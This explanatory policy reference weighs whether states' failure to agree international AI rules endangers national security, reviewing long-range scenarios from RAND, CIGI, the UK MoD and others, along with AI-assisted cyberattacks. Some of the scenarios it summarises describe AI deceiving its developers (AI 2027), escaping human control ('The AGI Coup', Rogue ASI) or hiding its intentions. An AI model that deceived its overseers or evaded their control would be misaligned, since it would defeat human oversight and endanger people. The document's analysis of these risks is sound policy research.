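# Failure to Agree International Rules for AI as a National Security Threat in Long-Range Scenarios

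## What does it mean to say that states lack adequate rules for AI?

International rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are the treaties, declarations, standards and shared expectations through which states try to govern how they and their companies build and use the technology. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes the international response to AI as "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding" in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). Governments and research institutes that write scenarios of the coming decades often warn that states may never agree on workable common rules, and that this failure would endanger national security.

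The warning contains two claims. The first is that states will not agree adequate international rules in time. The second is that the absence of these rules threatens national security, meaning a country's ability to protect its people, essential services and government. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need different evidence. Negotiations might fail completely while good defences, domestic law and the fear of retaliation keep countries safe. Or the rules might be vital and be agreed in time. A long record of failed conferences is relevant to the first claim but provides almost no evidence about the second.

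The word "itself" matters too, because AI can hurt a country in ways that no treaty would have prevented. If a criminal gang uses AI to shut down a hospital's computers, the attack supports the claim that the lack of rules is itself a threat only if some international rule would have made the attack less likely or less harmful. People who list the dangers of AI often don't compare a world with the rules to a world without them.

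### Kinds of rule

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. In cybersecurity, for example, a United Nations expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, one of which is that a state should not knowingly support hacking that deliberately damages critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, in breach of international law. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, distinguishes voluntary norms from rules in the strict sense, which oblige or forbid, and reports that diplomats keep blurring the two. For convenience, "rules" here covers both binding and non-binding agreements, which leaves open whether non-binding ones are good enough.

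A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, such as the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its title usually makes no legal difference. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, conventions, charters and protocols can all be treaties if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties. A political declaration sets out principles or aims without creating legal duties, though it may carry what the Department of Justice Canada calls "political or moral force". States often choose the word "declaration" to avoid creating such duties, as they did with the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. A technical standard is a common specification for making, measuring or testing something. For example, standard dimensions for shipping containers let a crane in one country lift a container packed in another.

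These agreements also differ in how many states take part. A bilateral agreement has two parties, as with the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on the future of Hong Kong, which is a treaty despite its name. A multilateral agreement has many parties, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined. A minilateral agreement is among a small, chosen group, such as the large economies of the G20. The usual argument for small groups, given in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that a few countries with shared aims and relevant abilities can move faster than a body that admits everyone.

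### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems that count as frontier change from month to month. A general-purpose system can do many different tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, but researchers disagree about which people and which work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the median human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asks whether a system can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

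Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for it, requiring that it reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had spent ten years on a single problem. A treaty that applied only above that bar would exclude much dangerous AI. Even a treaty that applied from AGI onward may start too late, since Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may appear before AI meets any definition of AGI.

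AI is also dual-use: the same system can serve civilian or military purposes, and protective or harmful ones. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's systems found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let someone with ordinary access to a machine take control of it. Defenders can use a list of these flaws to fix them, but an attacker who can produce the same list can use it to take over machines. A ban on AI would therefore also give up its protective uses, whereas governments can ban nerve gas and lose very little. For AI, they have to write rules about conduct, such as what a state may do with a system or which safeguards a developer needs before releasing one.

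### A test of adequacy

There is no accepted definition of "adequate" rules for AI. The working test below is this reference's own. Rules are adequate if they meet four conditions:

1. Coverage: they apply to the dangerous conduct.
2. Membership: they bind the actors capable of that conduct.
3. Compliance: they make breaches detectable or costly.
4. Timing: they arrive before the harm.

The test only makes sense when applied to one danger at a time, because an agreement to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons could meet all four conditions and do nothing about hacking.

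Tim Sweijs and Sofia Romansky set similar conditions in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI. They want norms to be adoptable, verifiable and enforceable. But they ask what helps a norm spread and take hold, and a norm can do that partly because it requires very little. The list above therefore includes coverage. Its compliance condition is looser than theirs, because either verification or enforcement can deter cheating without the other. A state that expects to get caught may fear its rivals' reaction even if the treaty sets no penalties, and a control built into hardware can make cheating harder even without monitoring.

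Counting signatures is not enough to judge a treaty's membership, because states are not the only capable actors. Chesterman stresses that private firms make many of the important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A treaty between states constrains those firms only if each state turns its promise into domestic law and enforces it. States do not always try to do this. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, for example, UN members made commitments of their own but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

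Rules for AI can come too early as well as too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Rules may also be needed before a system is released. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from the later moments when people use it widely and when it changes society. Some dangers begin as soon as the capability exists. If a stolen or misused system can do serious damage before it goes on sale, a treaty about products on the market comes too late.

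Suppose 150 states, but not the leading AI powers, sign a declaration that no state should use AI to attack power grids or hospitals, or let companies on its territory release systems that can carry out such attacks on their own. The declaration would pass the test for coverage, and for timing if no such attack has happened yet. It would fail on membership because the states most able to do the damage have made no commitment, and on compliance because it provides for no inspectors or penalties.

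A declaration with 150 signatures would have some value, because it might start to establish a norm. CIGI draws on an influential account of how norms grow, in which a few promoters push an idea, a critical number of key actors accept it, and others then follow until the behaviour becomes routine. But key actors have to accept the idea before others follow, and here the key actors are missing.

If only the United States and China signed a binding treaty with the same content, it might achieve more than the 150 signatures did, because the leading developers work in those two countries. The treaty would oblige both countries to comply, but they would still need some way to detect or penalize a breach.

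A pact would also cover a smaller share of those capable of an attack as AI became cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. A pact that binds everyone capable of a given attack in its first year could miss many governments and criminal groups by its sixth, even if no member breaks it, unless the two powers also stop the necessary systems from spreading or bring more states in. The trend may slow. Defenders also get cheaper AI, so safety need not fall as much as the pact's coverage does.

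### Four kinds of failure

People who say that states "failed to agree" on AI may mean any of four things. There may be no agreement, because talks collapsed or never began. There may be an agreement worded so weakly that every party can carry on as before. There may be a sound agreement that key states stay out of. Or states may join a sound agreement and then break it. An agreement that comes too late belongs in the first category, because it was not in place when the harm occurred.

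An empty agreement can be hard to distinguish from a broken one. CIGI describes "norm signalling", in which a state endorses a norm for its reputation but changes nothing. Other states interpret a norm so loosely that almost any behaviour fits it. In both cases, an outside observer sees states praising a text without changing their conduct.

Diplomats looking at the same record disagree about whether the rules are too weak or states are failing to follow them. According to Kastelic, Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua argued in the UN talks on cybersecurity between 2021 and 2025 that voluntary norms were too weak to keep the peace, and Russia proposed a binding convention. Canada, Germany, the United States and others replied that the problem was states' failure to follow the norms they already had. Delegations spoke on these questions more than 800 times over 11 sessions, but their closing statements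 show that neither camp had moved much. If the opponents of a convention were right, a new treaty would mostly have added rules that states would not follow.

### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, which planners use to test their plans. *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, recommends that officials consider several plausible futures to make their policies more resilient. A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event is by a given date. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060.

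Scenarios give no probabilities, so readers can't check them as they would a large set of forecasts, by counting how often events with a stated 50% chance happened. In the foreword to the British government's five AI scenarios, its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wrote that "they are not predictions", as Global Government Forum reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. If international talks were to collapse in three scenarios out of five, that would not mean the chance of collapse was 60%, because the writers might have chosen collapse as the hardest case to plan for. Sarma and colleagues point to defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

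Scenario authors build their stories from drivers, the forces that could shape future events. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* describes a method that rates each driver by its impact and its uncertainty. Drivers that score high on both are "critical uncertainties", and authors commonly create different scenarios by varying how these turn out. An outcome is what results from the drivers within the story.

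A failure to agree on AI rules can be either a driver or an outcome in a scenario. It is a driver when the author assumes that there are no common rules in 2040 and works out the consequences. Such a scenario may teach readers about the danger, but it gives them no reason to expect the failure. The failure is an outcome when the author reasons from, for example, great-power rivalry and rapid technical progress to collapsed talks. Readers can then check each step of the reasoning. Many scenarios mix the two, and a hurried reader can easily mistake an assumption for a finding.

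## How do long-range scenarios describe the failure?

The warning appears in two kinds of document. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies publish broad studies of the coming decades, in which AI is one trend among many and the decay of treaties is a separate theme. More recently, think tanks have started writing scenarios about AI alone, with far more detail on the technology and usually less on diplomacy.

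### General security foresight

The US National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the intelligence agencies, wrote *Global Trends 2040* for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2021. AGI then seemed remote enough for a chart in the technology chapter to call its emergence "unclear". In the chapter on world politics, *International*, the council expects the risk of war between states to rise because of new technology and a wider range of targets, a greater variety of actors, more difficult deterrence, and weakening or missing treaties and norms.

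Weak treaties are only one of the four causes, and the council doesn't estimate how much of the added risk comes from them, though it describes how they might do harm. Some states have repeatedly broken rules such as the ban on chemical weapons without being punished, which makes further breaches seem less risky. Many governments are also acquiring new weapons without clear doctrines for using them, so their rivals can't easily tell what would provoke a response. The council writes mostly about what is "likely", so this chapter is closer to a loose forecast than to a scenario.

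In this account, rivalry weakens the rules, and the lack of rules then makes the rivalry more dangerous. The council writes only a few lines on how this applies to AI. It thinks countries "may struggle" to agree limits, but could find reasons to do so if a crisis showed them the harm from unrestrained weapons development. It expects the heightened risk of conflict to last at least until states settle on new rules, and thinks smaller or regional groups may write many of them.

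The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks ahead to 2055. According to the full version, *GST 7*, the ministry's futures team drew on more than 10,000 people and visited 40 countries, some virtually. The team sorts possible worlds by how far power is held by states or spread among companies, cities and other groups, and by how far these actors cooperate or compete. The four resulting worlds are multilateralism (strong states that cooperate), multipolarity (strong states in rival blocs), a cooperative network of states and other actors, and fragmentation.

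Since no real future will fit neatly into one corner, the team also wrote five pathways, each with "watchpoints", or signs that the world may be heading that way. In the first, climate disruption, a new pandemic and other shocks push the great powers into a new multilateral settlement, and one watchpoint is a global agreement on technology regulation. In the second, the United States and its partners repair the existing institutions. In the third, China heads a new bloc and takes the lead on technology standards. In the fourth and darkest, arms-control talks fail, a devastating regional war follows, and governments still can't agree on a common approach. In the last, states slowly lose control, treaties become unworkable, and a network of companies takes over technology regulation.

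In three of the five scenarios, rules for technology do exist, written by governments together, by China or by a group of companies. British officials might well dislike Chinese or corporate rules, but that is a different complaint from having none. The UK Ministry of Defence treats cooperation as a driver, because it is one of the two axes that define the worlds. AI plays a surprisingly small part in it. The ministry's examples of dangers that might bring states together are climate change, organised crime, pandemics, weapons of mass effect and disruption in space, but not AI.

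The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2021* listed failure of technology governance as a risk in its own right. It defined this as the absence of globally accepted frameworks or regulations for critical digital technology because states had adopted incompatible systems and standards. Two blocs with strict but incompatible AI laws would meet that definition, while blocs that shared the same useless laws would not. The 2026 edition covers the decline of international institutions and the dangers of AI under separate headings, "Multipolarity without multilateralism" and "AI at large".

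### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) contains the scenarios, which the organisers had mostly drafted before the workshop, and an appendix on the discussion.

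The scenarios are set in 2030 and vary three things. The first is how capable AI has become, for which there are five paths:

- Stall: AI is barely better than today.
- Plateau: AI beats people at many tasks but is stuck on a few important ones.
- Fast: AI is still short of AGI but heading there.
- Accelerating: AI has reached AGI.
- Exponential: AI has reached superintelligence, which the report abbreviates to ASI.

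People either can or can't reliably make AI systems do what they intend. The frontier may have many developers with similar systems, two rivals (perhaps one American and one Chinese), or a single developer with an unassailable lead. Combining the five paths with these two levels of controllability and three patterns of actors gives 30 combinations.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five of 30 scenarios because thirty people couldn't discuss them all in a day. They preferred extreme scenarios, which they thought were harder and neglected by governments. They treated the plateau and fast paths as nearly interchangeable, because people living through a plateau couldn't be sure it would last. They left out AGI because they expect developers to run many fast copies of it and reach superintelligence almost at once. They kept two scenarios with controllable superintelligence, though they consider such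 control highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | International cooperation proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: AI is little better than in 2026 but more reliable and in wide use | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Rules on autonomous weapons, some coordination on safety |
| Precarious Precipice: AI is just short of AGI | Arms races, accidents, people gradually losing their say in decisions | Common reliability standards, shared limits on adoption, a way to pause work on AGI everywhere |
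| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable superintelligences | Catastrophic war between those who control them | Agreements to limit conflict and coordinate use |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Lasting global tyranny | International checks on whoever controls it, possibly joint control |
| Rogue ASI: one or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction | A binding agreement, at least among the leading AI powers, to prevent it |

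International cooperation appears in every row, but for different reasons. In Precarious Precipice, the problem is competitive pressure. A country falls behind if it adopts too little AI and becomes dependent on systems it doesn't fully understand if it adopts too much. Even a government that knew the right level might be unable to keep to it while its rivals went further, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose that countries agree on limits.

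On Hyperpower, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that a faction controlling both a country's army and the world's only superintelligence might be able to ignore the country's courts and legislature, even in a well-established democracy. They therefore suggest that an organisation whose members include rival military superpowers could control the system. If one member tried to seize the system, the others could threaten to retaliate. On this view, citizens of a democracy might be safer with the most powerful AI under international control than under their own government's. They add that a small faction might also capture the international body, so it would need careful design.

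The recommended response to Rogue ASI is for governments to prevent the system from being built, because once it can outthink people it is probably too late to stop. As a last resort, governments would have a joint emergency plan that could include shutting down the internet and destroying the data centre where the system runs.

The report gives no probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make preparation a duty. This argument about stakes is easily mistaken for a forecast. A contributor to a policy forum from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, wrote that the workshop had concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The workshop actually found that governments should prepare for a full range of futures, including that one. The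 same contributor reported that more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators had called superintelligence a national security priority. But according to the Network for Strategic Analysis, Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 did not address security and military questions, so the workshop had little influence on it.

### What the participants talked about

The appendix is in some ways more useful than the scenarios because the participants often discussed relations between states. Their recurring worries included pre-emptive strikes and inadequate governance.

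One group imagined that the United States had the only controllable superintelligence. Several of its members thought nuclear confrontation was the main risk, and one suggested that an adversary might start it to stop the American lead from growing. The group also considered a false agreement, in which the leading country pretends to destroy its system but secretly carries on. This would be a breach of an agreement rather than a failure to reach one, and it would be hard to detect.

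Another group imagined that China had the superintelligence and found no benefits. Some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They saw the United States as an ally whose values would make its superintelligence less threatening. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, the suggestion was "to hope to be on their good side". Such hope is a weak security policy, and it shows how little control a middle-sized country might have over its own safety in such a world.

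The group on Rogue ASI was the most hopeful about treaties, because every country has a reason to avoid extinction. Some members proposed using less capable AI systems to monitor an agreement between states that didn't trust each other, but they accepted that geopolitical competition might still push development forward. In the closing session, one participant said that "mutual disarmament will not happen" between rival powers, and another felt that international discussion had moved away from safety since the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

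These are the impressions of about 30 people on one day, and a later section discusses how much such evidence can support. They do show that participants could easily imagine ways an agreement could fail, even though none of the scenarios they had been given described one.

### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible, without giving a date for its arrival, and examine how it might affect the balance of power. Their eight scenarios combine two patterns of development (many actors develop AGI, or one actor leads) with four outcomes (the United States is strengthened, its adversaries are strengthened, both are weakened, or development halts). They chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their probability. To test and revise their ideas, they interviewed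 26 people, mostly AI experts, and they warn that this may have tilted the scenarios towards technical factors.

International rules matter most in three of the eight scenarios. In "Cold War 2", AGI is so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China end up with roughly equal systems, and both use them in weapons, cyber operations and the economy. Their rivalry makes it hard to coordinate on safety, so they fail to agree on rules, and their differing standards make accidents more likely. To reduce the risk, Pavel and colleagues suggest more transparency about AGI development and unofficial talks between experts, known as Track Two diplomacy.

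"The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both join but secretly break it. Monitoring is patchy, so each country watches the other for suspicious scientific breakthroughs or bursts of economic growth. The treaty does well on two of the four conditions for adequate rules, coverage and membership, but badly on compliance. It still slows AGI development and keeps AGI away from terrorists and other groups outside state control.

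In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap. Companies release powerful models openly, thieves steal others, and export controls on chips don't work. States, firms and criminals all run their own systems, some of them badly tested. Pavel and colleagues name failed governance as one cause of this chaos, but much of it results simply from the low cost of the technology. Even if every government signed and kept an agreement, it would be hard to enforce on so many people.

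Agreement with China is unnecessary in the two scenarios that suit the United States best. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States and its allies align their rules and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. In "The New '90s", the United States dominates AGI on its own. If either scenario is plausible, a country could do well without worldwide rules, although both assume that developers or governments keep the technology safe.

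The outcomes also depend on how the losing side reacts. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" starts from nearly the same position as "The New '90s", with an American lead protected by controls on chips, but here China believes it will fall permanently behind. It might respond by threatening to take Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and the crisis could turn into a war. Nobody in the story tries to negotiate. The best American future and one of the worst differ largely in whether China accepts its position, which is a strong reason to doubt that an American lead could replace an agreement.

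Rules play a smaller part in the last two scenarios. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI favours authoritarian government, and China gains. In "The AGI Coup", cautious companies and militaries fall behind less cautious ones, until AI systems escape human control. An international limit might have eased the pressure to abandon caution, but the scenario doesn't cover that possibility.

In drafts written before the interviews, Pavel and colleagues sorted the possible outcomes under two headings, "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses". The interviewees said a lot about governance, but they also regularly named the centralisation of AGI development, meaning how many actors carry it out, as a critical factor. Centralisation became one of the final axes, and governance became one influence among several instead of the organising idea.

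Two outcomes changed between the draft and the final report. In the draft, "The Corked Bottle" was a win for governance, in which people judged AGI too dangerous and stopped. In the final report, the treaty exists but its two most important members cheat. Domination by one country or alliance was a loss for governance in the draft, but the final report lists American domination as a favourable result for the United States. Pavel and colleagues don't explain each change, but their interviewees doubted that international frameworks would work, mainly because of conflicting national interests and the speed of the technology. Some still wanted a single international laboratory for AGI, modelled on CERN, the European physics organisation, while others wanted permanent American leadership with trusted partners.

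Many of the experts RAND interviewed thought that a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern, but a participant at the Ottawa workshop observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence "in fewest hands". Both can be right, since having few developers would make an agreement easier to reach but its failure more dangerous.

### Stories with more than one ending

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow work. Those limits, rather than a treaty, hold AI back, so the scenario is no evidence that governments could agree to restrain it.

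*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional American company as it uses AI to speed up its own research, with a Chinese competitor close behind. The company finds signs that its most advanced system is deceiving it. In one ending, the Americans race on for fear of losing to China, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, they avert this disaster by slowing down, bringing in outside experts and regaining control of the AI. They reach a settlement with China only afterward.

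This usefully challenges the idea that worldwide rules are the only solution, but it is hard to carry out, because the company and its government have to slow down while they still believe a rival may overtake them.

### The missing axis

The Ottawa grid has no axis for cooperation between states. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the geopolitical situation among many "other variables", along with pandemics, trade crises and the ability of public officials to understand AI. They say they mostly left these out of the scenarios or assumed them implicitly, and they invite readers to try other values. They then discuss cooperation as a policy response. Failed governance is therefore a background assumption in all five scenarios, except for one variant of Hyperpower, described in a single line, in which several governments jointly control the superintelligence.

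There are decent reasons for this. A fourth axis with only two settings would have doubled the combinations to 60. Planners also commonly build scenarios from things they can't control and treat their own choices as responses. An agreement between Washington and Beijing is at least partly each government's own choice.

But the workshop was in Ottawa, and Canada can't control whether the United States and China cooperate, so for Canadian officials that is as much an outside uncertainty as the pace of AI progress. Cass-Beggs and da Mota come close to acknowledging this when they advise other governments to prepare agreements that the AI powers could join later. A Canadian planner would also want to know what to do if the AI powers never join, which none of the five scenarios is designed to address.

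The grid also makes it hard to judge whether the lack of rules is itself a threat, because no two of the five scenarios differ only in whether there is an agreement. Cass-Beggs and da Mota come closest to that comparison in a footnote to Precarious Precipice. They write that a coordinated global ban could deliberately hold AI below AGI. The ban would be hard to maintain, but if it held, the result could be "highly prosperous while significantly less precarious" than the same plateau reached by accident. Their earlier explanation of why nobody could rely on a plateau to last also makes an exception for one imposed by policy. The footnote is their most direct claim about what rules would achieve, and no workshop group was assigned to examine it.

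Cooperation could also change the three things the grid does measure. A ban would hold down capability, a slower race would give researchers more time to make systems controllable, and an international laboratory could reduce the number of frontier developers. Readers who treat the axes as fixed by technology will underestimate how much governments can change them. They may also miss the harm a bad agreement could do, for instance if most countries stopped and one cheated, leaving it the only country at the frontier.

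The gap isn't limited to this workshop. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins by observing that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China has received less rigorous attention than the technology's path. One exception is *AI Futures* from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, which makes governance the central question. Its "pivotal uncertainty" is how far complexity, uncertainty and speed will overwhelm leaders and institutions. The British grid has an axis for cooperation but none for AI capability.

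Two RAND scenarios, "Cold War 2" and "The Corked Bottle", come closest to a fair comparison of outcomes with and without a treaty. In both, AGI is expensive and the United States and China distrust each other, but only "The Corked Bottle" has a treaty. The treaty slows development and limits its spread, but the two powers remain suspicious and the situation stays highly unstable. Pavel and colleagues evidently believe that a poorly monitored treaty would gain time without bringing security. Because they wrote both scenarios, the comparison illustrates their reasoning but can't confirm it. The comparison is also imperfect because only "The Corked Bottle" has an accident that scares governments before the treaty.

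### Rules that wait for a disaster

In several of these documents, agreement depends on a crisis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence thinks crises could create the incentive for rules. In the British pathway to renewed multilateralism, that incentive comes from climate disruption, a pandemic and other shocks. The treaty in "The Corked Bottle" follows an AI accident. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set aside political feasibility when listing policies. They justify this by citing the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, each of which suddenly changed what governments were willing to do.

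Relying on a crisis to bring about adequate rules is uncomfortable, because the rules have to arrive before the harm and a crisis is itself a harm. The accident would have to be bad enough to frighten governments but mild enough to leave them time to act. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their own scenario works only if the warning comes early in the development of AGI. A slow loss of human influence over decisions, such as the one in Precarious Precipice, may never produce a single shocking event, and neither would a superintelligence that hid its intentions until it was too late to stop it.

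A crisis could also make agreement harder. If an accident looks like an attack, or if each side blames the other, governments may conclude that they need more AI and fewer inspectors. The British defence planners allowed for something like this in their pathway to a deglobalised world, where governments still fail to agree on what to do next after a devastating war.

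## How would missing rules endanger a country?

For each way missing rules could harm a country, it helps to ask which rule would have prevented or reduced the harm, who would have had to follow that rule, and whether one government could have achieved the same protection alone.

*Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, uses a formula familiar to security officials: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. A threat consists of the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed, and FAS counts weak governance as one. The consequence is the harm that follows. Under this formula, missing rules make other threats more likely to succeed or more harmful.

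By December 2026, there had been real cases of two of the five routes discussed here, AI-assisted hacking and AI systems acting outside their operators' control. The other three, runaway military escalation, biological attack and a decisive advantage for one state, are still supported by argument rather than real cases. The evidence that competition makes developers cut safety work is indirect.

### Faster escalation between militaries

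Several armed forces already use decision-support systems, AI that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, explains how these systems could make a crisis harder to control. One country adopts them to act faster than its rival, which adopts them to keep up. Both then have less time to check the recommendations. Each keeps its abilities secret, so the other assumes the worst. If a system fails, or meets a situation unlike its training data, leaders may feel they must approve a response before they understand what has happened.

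Nuclear weapons make the danger worse. AI in early-warning systems could produce false alarms. AI could also weaken a government's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, which would give it a reason to fire early. Supporters of military AI, however, expect more accurate targeting and fewer casualties, and better information could also calm a crisis. Garcia gives no example of a crisis in which the whole sequence occurred.

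A useful rule would require people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, give them a minimum time to decide, and set up a way for rivals to explain an accident quickly. A government could adopt the first two parts on its own, which would protect the world from that government's mistakes. But it can't slow its rival's systems or make the rival less secretive, so both sides would have to adopt the rule to get the full benefit.

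The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a partial test. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI...* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled military system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages less than a minute and a half per target, although teams can work on many targets at once. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

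The causes are disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

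The Minab attack is weak evidence that missing rules cause such harm, because the laws of war already applied. They required the attackers to tell civilian sites from military ones, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They don't specify how recent the intelligence on a target must be, or how long a person must spend reviewing it. If the press reports are right, a more specific rule on these points might have saved the children, but the United States could have adopted one without anyone else's agreement.

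The answer is different for Iran, because no Iranian law could make a foreign military check its target list. Iran's protection depended on a rule that its enemy would follow. Minab also isn't a case of AI-driven escalation, since the war had already begun.

### Spread of the ability to attack

Other developers usually catch up with the company that first develops a new AI ability, and some publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, including by removing the safeguards. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. In later tests reported by The Decoder, the lag was about four months on some measures and about seven on a simulated network attack. A standard test run cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models, $46 with the Chinese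 open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to the same article. A cheaper run may be less successful, but an attacker can afford many more of them.

Evidence that AI-assisted cyberattacks were rising came about two months after the rise began, an example of the evidence dilemma. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. Officials still saw no matching rise on 3 November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September.

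*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the November announcement, which covers organisations in several sectors. One AI-driven attack reportedly compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups are using the same kind of software. Yet the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

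If the NCSC is right, most victims could have protected themselves, with help from their own governments, and a treaty would have added little. International rules still have a smaller role in its account, because the attackers relied on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to closed ones. A country can use its own laws to punish resellers at home, but not to punish those abroad or stop a foreign developer from publishing a model.

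AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test that gives a reason to doubt that good practice will remain enough. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

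GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In its response, the NCSC still called the result part of "a major step change". It also told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

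The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly exploited neglected security. Zero Energy suggests that the best models can also break into more carefully secured networks. If open models stay four to seven months behind the best ones, anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities during 2027. But AISI warns that past lags don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps.

The rule that would help most is a shared limit on publishing models with such abilities until defenders have had time to repair their systems. Every country with a developer near the frontier, including China, would have to follow it. If the United States alone restricted its companies, it would gain roughly the time that developers elsewhere need to catch up. A few months would help defenders repair software, but the restriction would have to be repeated with each new generation of models. The limit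 would also hinder defenders, who use open models too.

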